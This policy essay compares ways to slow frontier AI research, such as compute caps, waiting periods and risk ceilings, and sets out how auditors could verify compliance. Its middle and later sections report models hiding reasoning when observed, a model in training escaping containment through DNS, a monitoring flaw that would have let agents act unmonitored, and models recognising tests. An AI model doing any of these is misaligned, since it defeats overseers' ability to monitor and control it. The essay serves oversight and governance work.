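Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent on capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it took effect in January 2027. Waiting periods would gain less time, about four months for a 60-day wait by Gould and Bostock's estimate. These estimates probably share most of their assumptions, because Gould and Bostock used the model of AI progress built by Dean and Larsen's group, the AI Futures Project.

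A much simpler calculation gives a delay of the same order. Suppose progress depends only on the total research compute a company has used so far, its chips grow 2.5-fold a year, and research used 64 percent of them until the cap. Without a cap, the company would double that total in about 9 months. With research capped at 15 percent, doubling would take about 22 months, a delay of 13 months. Reaching ten times the starting total would take 48 months instead of 30. The delay would never exceed 1.6 years, which is how long the company's chips would take to grow enough to bring research compute back to its level before the cap.

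### Early delay and late delay

For its August proposals, the AI Futures Project ran its model with the median assumptions of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It assumed that the minimums for customers and safety research took effect when companies reached "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. In the model, the minimums slowed progress mostly early on, while the nine-month rule slowed it mostly later.

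A cap that slows all research in the same proportion buys little time once progress is fast. In the invented example of five model generations, a cap that halved the speed of research throughout would double the length of every generation, adding 6 months to the first but only about 11 days to the fifth. A three-month wait would add nothing to the first generation and about 34 days to the fifth.

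The group prefers the later delay but acknowledges one good argument for an earlier one. While companies' security is weak, rivals can steal or distil what the leading developers build, so a long period with weaker models gives them less to take.

### Whether research runs on chips or on labour

All these estimates depend on how much AI research relies on compute for experiments and how much on the labour of the people and AI agents who plan them, which nobody has measured well. Suppose AI agents give a company a hundred times as much research labour while its stock of chips stays the same. If labour can replace chips (economists call the two substitutes), the agents plan each experiment more carefully, run fewer useless ones, and progress becomes many times faster. If it can't (the two are complements), a hundred times as many ideas have to wait for the same chips to be tested, and progress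 speeds up only a little.

Experiments use most of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. But labour might still be able to replace some of the compute used for experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and their results were inconclusive.

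Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better methods > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better methods at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

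The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain on people's own tasks also overstates the gain in research, because labour is only one of research's inputs. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, and they note that OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over those two years, but weak evidence about 2027.

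In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, examine what would happen after full automation. Better methods would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but further improvements would become harder to find. Historical data from three subfields suggest that the automated workforce would grow more than fast enough to compensate. If that continued and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

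Compute is one possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models and may get better at it.

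Other recent work also leaves the matter open. In the model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They found about the same relationship between training compute and task length in two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That supports the part of the model about training, but it does not show what a hundred thousand automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper from October, notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves it out of its model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the compute bottleneck the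 best objection to the idea of a software-only explosion.

How much time the two main kinds of limit would buy depends on whether experiments or labour is the bottleneck in research. If experiments are the bottleneck, a compute cap slows research almost in proportion to the cut, while a rule that restricts researchers to older models does little, because a shortage of chips would have held up the work of better AI assistants anyway. If labour is the bottleneck, the rule on older models has a strong effect, and a compute cap still has some, because AI systems that do research run on chips that count towards the cap. The cap is therefore the safer choice for a government that does not know which bottleneck applies.

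The length of the delay is still uncertain. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent leaves research with a little under a quarter of its compute. If research output varies with compute to the power 0.8, output falls to 31 percent of its former level. If the power is 0.4, it falls only to 56 percent. Both exponents are invented, and they would give very different delays. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomised amounts of labour and compute to find how output really depends on them. A far cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

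### The stockpile of chips and ideas

A common objection to limits is that progress builds up unused while they are in force, then causes a jump in capability when they end. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* examines this objection for a six-month pause in large training runs, like the one the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

As a rough estimate, if the compute used to train frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 3.7-fold in six months. The first run after the pause could therefore use about 3.7 times as much effective compute as the run the pause prevented. That one run would bring the developer much, but not all, of the way back to its old trend.

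The essay adds that a badly timed pause can do more harm than good. It describes a "critical window", a range of capability in which models are close enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, but not yet dangerous. A pause that ends before developers reach the window adds no time inside it. If the rebound then takes developers through the window faster than they would have gone without a pause, researchers have less time to study the models that matter most.

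A stockpile also makes a limit harder to keep in force. As chips and methods improve, training a model that breaks the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can afford to do it. The reward for breaking the limit also grows, because the first to do so gains a bigger jump in capability.

The essay proposes a longer, more gradual slowdown. A cap that rises slowly, and stays in place until developers have passed through the critical window, lengthens the whole period instead of delaying it. It also relieves some of the pressure along the way. The essay would limit all research compute, because companies use it to discover most new methods. It would also set a progressive tax just below the cap and, as a backstop, a ceiling on single training runs.

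The stockpile may also grow more slowly than a simple projection suggests, because a limit that lasted for years could weaken demand for chips and reduce investment in making better ones. But if computing power were as scarce as it was in late 2026, customers would probably use most of what research gave up, and chip production would continue much as before. Few chips would then sit idle, but a company could move many of the chips serving customers back to research within days.

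The objection is strong against a short pause that begins early. It is weaker against a long slowdown that tightens as models become more dangerous, though whoever runs such a slowdown must enforce it as the temptation to break it grows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover reply correctly that almost every way of slowing AI creates some stockpile, but this does not help anyone choose between a large stockpile and a small one. The AI Futures Project calls the stockpile "dry tinder" and worries about it more under an international agreement, which could last for decades, than under American rules that might last a year.

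Even the essay accepts that a complete pause would be right in some cases, for example if danger appeared without warning at some level of capability, or if the necessary preparations took so long that only a complete pause would allow enough time for them.

### Conditions for lifting a limit

The extra time is meant for work on alignment, monitoring and security. A limit therefore needs a condition that shows when this work has succeeded. Otherwise it will end on a set date, regardless of what has been learned by then.

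The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal of 30 November depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published twelve days earlier, defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning before cheating is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

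Examiners could turn this into a measurable test by prompting a model to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor detects it. OpenAI has not proposed a pass mark, and choosing one would be difficult. A monitor that catches 99 percent of attempts still misses a hundred in every ten thousand, and a company's agents take far more actions than that in a day. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote down less of its reasoning for a reader. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on Astra, say that recent generations have become harder to oversee, so developers cannot assume that models will become easier to monitor over time.

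A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI says that it introduced safety cases in 2026 and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. During research, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. At each stage, reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may review their decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but competitors and governments have no part in the decision.

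A regulator could use the same instrument with outside judges. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests giving a company with an approved safety case a larger allowance of research compute. Safety work would then directly increase the company's capacity for other research, which gives it equally strong reasons to do the work and to exaggerate the results.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

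The AI Futures Project regards the pace of progress as only a proxy for the risk of catastrophe, and its preferred long-term rule would limit that risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely a company is to cause an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. A government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep it below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

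The group bases its example on assumptions it calls highly uncertain. At full speed, AI would take a year and a half to get from Automated Coder to systems that outperform top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75 percent risk of takeover. With the ceiling in place, the United States could reduce the risk to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month.

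If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of disaster a month, the chance that all of them avoid it for 17 months is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 40 percent. But the transition takes roughly 17 months at full speed, and the rule is supposed to make it longer. If it lasted 30 months, the ceiling for each company would have to be just under 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. These figures assume a constant ceiling, whereas the group would allow more risk in the later months than in the early ones because it expects the danger to rise.

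The group itself calls the figure enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for a far worse outcome. The group still thinks companies might find the figure extremely hard to meet. They would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

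The main attraction of a risk ceiling is that, unlike a compute cap, it rewards safety measures other than delay. A company could be allowed to go faster if it chose a design whose reasoning people can read, even at ten times the cost, or if it withdrew a model that it had caught trying to influence its successor.

The estimate is the weak point, because there is no record of past takeovers to check a 1 percent chance against, and small choices in procedure would decide which companies pass. If three assessors estimate 0.2, 0.9 and 5 percent, the average is about 2 percent and the company fails the 1 percent limit, but it would pass if the rule used the middle estimate. The risk assessments that companies already allow contain no such figures. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as irreversible. If a chief executive can no longer switch off a data centre, that is an early warning,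 but people will dispute what it means. If governments wait until a billion people have died, they may have lost the power to act.

The AI Futures Project lists further problems. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. A hostile government could use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a cap that applies equally to all. Monthly estimates could also leave out slower dangers, such as the theft of a model, and give companies little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to produce results.

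| Condition | What would satisfy it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring threshold | Reliable monitoring; no figure | Not stated |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Protections sufficient for the model's capabilities and access | OpenAI, with oversight by its foundation's board committee |
| Risk ceiling of the AI Futures Project | Less than 1% risk of takeover a month, as an example | Outside assessors, under a government rule |
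| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress | Anthropic |
| Waiting period after training | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law | The calendar, unless an agency extends the wait |

Only the risk ceiling and the 14-day waiting period have numbers. Anyone can check whether the waiting period has passed, but that doesn't measure safety. The risk ceiling addresses safety directly, but there is no way to measure the risk yet.

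### What companies did with their pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments, extend its monitoring and run extra exercises in which testers attacked its defences. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about alignment before the largest one. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

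Despite the hardening, a model in training exploited a configuration error in September and reached an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, says that another model monitoring the training detected the breach. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Since then, it has continually had teams of its strongest models try to escape. It has also built a central system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds, and it requires an approved safety case for every job in which a model acts as an agent.

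These changes improved containment, and the monitoring system had caught the September fault. They do not show that the models became less inclined to break out, because an agent without a connection cannot reach the internet even if it is inclined to. Anews reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards under which a cautious company would not fall behind its competitors.

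Without a new incident, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused general releases of new ones, and moved staff to security and monitoring. It reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were and how many remain. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 percent on the day of the announcement, but one day's price is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost.

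Both companies described the work they did in these weeks, but neither reported how often its models misbehaved before and after the pause. The pauses are therefore evidence only that a few weeks of concentrated work can improve a company's security. Security is the easier part of the problem, because an engineer can confirm that a flaw is gone.

There is little evidence on how much the extra time would help alignment research. The most encouraging result that Chan and colleagues cite is an experiment from April 2026 in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. The problem was how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. This suggests that AI labour can speed up at least some safety research, and that time with capable models is worth more than time without them. But the experiment covered a single problem with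 a clear measure of success. There is no such measure for whether a model has hidden aims, and extra labour helps less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. People may also lose the expertise to judge the work as they hand more of it to AI. The AI Futures Project's estimated drop in risk from 75 to 40 percent is a judgement about what time would achieve, and no experiment supports it.

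### When to start

Pachocki thinks the time to slow down is close. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Amodei wants to slow down now, in what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Dean Ball prefers slowing to a rate still well above today's, so his slowdown would have to begin later.

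All members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive limits would be right at about the time of the Automated Coder milestone, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Starting earlier delays that milestone and sets a precedent, but adds less time after it. Waiting is risky because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind.

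Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress propose preparing now and acting only if automated research crosses a risk threshold. Their plan therefore depends on where the threshold is set and on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed it.

Such a trigger could take several forms. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of research contributions that AI produces and the growth of algorithmic efficiency, so that governments can prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent condition could also serve, if companies measured research productivity properly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests combining several indicators and letting some limits take effect automatically, since officials might decide too slowly. It also gives the counterargument that a government with the power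 to slow AI may use that power when something else would work better.

The thresholds that companies have set for themselves may be triggered too late. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. One indicator applies only when a model already does AI research better than the best humans. The other requires a fivefold acceleration lasting several months. Six months at five times the old pace would bring two and a half years of progress, and the post puts the total at about three years when the climb to that pace is included. Anthropic's threshold was a twofold acceleration. METR estimated Anthropic's pace in October at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would be just below that threshold and far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable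 model without them.

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response, and a year may not be enough for what some advocates want to do. Dean and Larsen doubt that their cap alone would prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to adopt a plan for an international agreement, either their own group's or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's. The AI Futures Project estimates that American limits alone could gain at most a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. On that view, the case for a domestic cap depends largely on whether governments would use the year to negotiate.

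## Checking compliance inside a company

A government can check its own companies much more easily than it can check a rival state. Where the law allows, it can demand a company's records, send inspectors into its offices and prosecute executives who lie. Chip makers, cloud providers and power companies also keep records of their dealings with the company. The UN advisory brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount and allocation of computing power.

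*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts: inspectors confirm that a company's declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and that there are no undeclared uses. Hidden data centres are mainly a problem for agreements between states. Inside one country, it is usually harder to find out what known chips were doing than to find hidden ones.

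### An audit, step by step

The auditor starts with an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents, including those of its subsidiaries and joint ventures. Purchase orders should match the suppliers' sales records, rental contracts should match the cloud providers' invoices, and electricity bills give a rough check on the total. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s has 168 million chip-hours available in two weeks, and the auditor has to find out how the company used them.

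The next records to check are those of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. They normally show who started a job, how many chips it used and for how long, but they can lack details that an auditor needs. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* describes an academic cluster whose records show that a job used a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) but not which model. Nvidia's GB200 does about as much 16-bit arithmetic in an hour as an H100 does in two and a half, so a total of computing used that is based on such records could be badly wrong.

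The company also produces these records itself. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that current GPUs provide little trusted information about their own activity, and that a resourceful owner can modify them. The auditor therefore compares the scheduler's records with bills and contracts, because falsifying all of them consistently is hard. For example, if a company says half its chips served paying customers, it should have invoices for about that much use.

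The auditor then checks how the company has classified its jobs. If a customer's contract forbids keeping transcripts, the auditor sees only the account, model and token count, and has to confirm that the account belongs to a real customer.

The auditor then adds up the chip-hours. If the logged jobs used 150 million and another 12 million were idle, 6 million are missing, or 3.6 percent of the total. Crashed jobs and faulty logging could explain the gap. But at 40 percent utilisation, 6 million H100-hours provide about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a training run more than eight times as large as MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

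The total can be right even when the labels are false, so the auditor also inspects a random sample of jobs. To check a training job, an engineer can load a saved copy of the model, rerun a short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The match will only be approximate, because chips do not always round numbers the same way. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

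Repeated sampling is much more likely to include mislabelled compute than a single sample. If 2 percent of the compute is mislabelled, one sample of 30 projects has about a 45 percent chance of including some of it. Six such samples, taken over three months of fortnightly reports, have a 97 percent chance.

Finally, the auditor interviews staff separately and in private. Two engineers who used the same cluster should give similar accounts of what it did in a given week. Interviews need little preparation, but their value depends on how well people can lie. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce a minimum for customers if the penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors to have the same access as a privileged employee.

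Even a careful audit leaves some error. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies strong reasons to look for loopholes. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would then return to the level before the cap in 1.2 years instead of 1.6, which would weaken the cap but still leave it worth having.

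### Which limits are hardest to check

A ceiling on training runs is the easiest limit to check if it is set near today's largest runs. The auditor needs the FLOP total for each model, including the models it descends from. For the company with 500,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, or two fifths of its capacity for two weeks, and many employees would know about it. A low ceiling would be much harder to check, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.4 percent of that capacity, well within the unexplained gap in the example.

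Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in the counting rules create loopholes, and they want standards that do not discourage companies from reducing risk. For example, a rule that counted safety testing towards the ceiling would give a company a reason to test less. Developers might also split a large job into smaller ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect this using information that cloud providers have. If a developer runs its own data centres, the auditor would instead have to look for related jobs in the company's records.

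An allocation cap is harder to check because every job needs a label, and experts will disagree about some labels. But a mislabelled job matters in proportion to the chips it uses, so an auditor can concentrate on the largest jobs and sample the rest.

A limit on using AI for research is usually the hardest to check, because someone has to judge what a model was doing. If 5,000 employees each start 20 sessions with an AI agent every working day, they start a million sessions in ten working days. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time would mislabel 10,000 of them. The auditor also cannot concentrate on the largest sessions, because a model might suggest a better training method in a session that uses a few seconds of chip time.

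To verify a waiting period, an auditor would also need most of the information that the other limits require. Lifland explains that the auditor must confirm that no internal job runs a restricted model and that all of the company's chips are accounted for. The auditor must also check that nobody is bringing in research done by the same model through a customer account or by another company's model.

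The ranking changes if the rule has no exemptions. If a new model may not run on any internal chip for any purpose, an auditor only has to identify which models are running, which is easier than labelling every research job. Any exemption for safety work or product development means the auditor must again judge what each session is for. Lawmakers who want an exemption should therefore first ask whether anyone can check it.

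### What outside evaluators have seen so far

Outsiders had much less access in the past. When METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, the company shared existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

In July 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to test its system for monitoring agents. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production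 safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the patches, and a compliance audit would need to.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Negotiations over the details were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. On 14 October, METR publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

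Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval.

METR's November report on Anthropic came from an earlier, separate arrangement, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. It shows that an outsider can examine data on training and computing power without the company publishing them. But the report's redactions force readers to rely on METR's judgement more than they should, which METR concedes, according to Infobae.

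On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It said these also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings.

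| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions | The Straits Times |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Most internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | CNA |
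| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence | Zvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing about models that are only in internal use | Zvi |

OpenAI gives assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it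 or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but the agreed first phase covers only the one training run. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor who examines only one run could miss most of these incidents. Zvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

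None of these arrangements, as the companies have described them, includes a count of chip-hours. Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The evaluators have found flaws and published an unwelcome estimate of the pace of research, which is good evidence that outsiders can do useful work inside a company. It is weaker evidence that they could enforce a cap, because the companies agreed to every review and could limit what the reviewers saw.

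### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank does not choose its examiners.

To limit conflicts of interest, Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It also separates METR's embedded team from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects. Donations also give METR some independence. In August, it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. At OpenAI, the distinction between assessor and supplier is less clear. Zvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

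If the limit were set by law, a regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, so that a company could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The regulator would have to offer high pay, because frontier companies want to hire the same people who can read training code well enough to spot a false label. It could also bar auditors from joining a company they had recently inspected, though that would make the job less attractive.

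Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that knew the training methods of several frontier developers would attract much more capable attackers, so companies can reasonably argue for keeping some records on their own premises.

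### Employees who report violations

A whistleblower can reveal things the company has kept out of its records. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92 percent if 50 people know and 23 percent if five know. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large secret training run than a single team's use of a banned model to help with its research. A manager who picks loyal colleagues would lower both figures.

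OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Zvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other staff from talking to assessors. The three researchers say the new rules on conversations make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

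A law could remove much of this risk by letting employees give any relevant information to an official auditor in confidence, even if their contracts forbid it. Disclosure to the press, by contrast, could spread methods that help other developers go faster. The auditor would also have to protect the source, because if only four people knew about a job, asking about it might reveal who had reported it.

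### Attestation from secure hardware

Some chips can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software they ran. When the chip starts a program, it calculates a short code, or hash, from the program's contents. Any change to the program produces a different hash. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. An auditor can then compare the hash with those of approved programs without seeing the programs themselves.

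Attestation is particularly well suited to checking compliance with a waiting period. Each internal server could attest which model weights it had loaded, and the auditor could compare the hashes of those weights with a list of hashes for permitted models. A list of banned models would not work, because changing a single weight in a banned model would give it a new hash.

Attestation helps less with an allocation cap. It can prove that a certain training program ran for 10,000 hours, but someone still has to read the program and decide whether it served safety or capabilities. It also doesn't cover chips that provide no attestations, so the auditor still needs the inventory.

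The AI Futures Project thinks a company would find such checks hard to break without physically tampering with hardware in its own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. Tampering is a much greater concern between states, and inspectors might need separate devices attached to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around verification features on chips until researchers solve several technical and security problems.

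The industry has begun to build shared tools for commercial reasons. In August, OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing, announced TRACE, an open standard it developed with AMD, Intel and others. TRACE covers hardware-backed records of which software ran and which rules governed it. The standard's existence does not show that anyone can use it to audit a frontier training run. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement are not ready to deploy.

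### Using AI to read the records

People cannot read a million agent sessions a fortnight, so auditors will have to use AI. METR already did so when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them, or about $300 per transcript. Ordinary research sessions are much shorter. If each cost $3 to check, a million would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

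The more serious problem is that METR found its AI agents often unreliable and could not be sure they were describing the other agents' behaviour correctly. METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise METR's usage limits, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A company under a legal limit should not be able to control how much work its auditor can do.

An auditor can measure an AI reviewer's reliability by planting known violations in the records. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, it catches about 90 percent of violations like those. Subtle real violations may be harder to find than planted ones. The auditor should also use models from more than one developer, since a model might overlook faults that it shares with the models it is checking.

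AI reviewers could make deeper audits more acceptable to companies. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can shut down an AI reviewer and erase its memory, whereas a human auditor who reads a new training method cannot forget it. The AI reviewer could read the code inside a sealed system and report only whether the company had labelled the job correctly. The company would need evidence that the reviewer could not send out anything else, and the auditor would need evidence that the company had not altered the reviewer, both of which attestation could help provide.

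### Models that recognise tests

Unlike counts of FLOP and chip-hours, checks on limits based on capability or assessed risk depend on how a model behaves. If a model performs worse or behaves better when it recognises a test, an auditor could reach the wrong conclusion even when both the auditor and the company are honest. The problem predates GPT-6 Astra. In 2025 Anthropic reported signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the situation as artificial in about 13 percent of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*.

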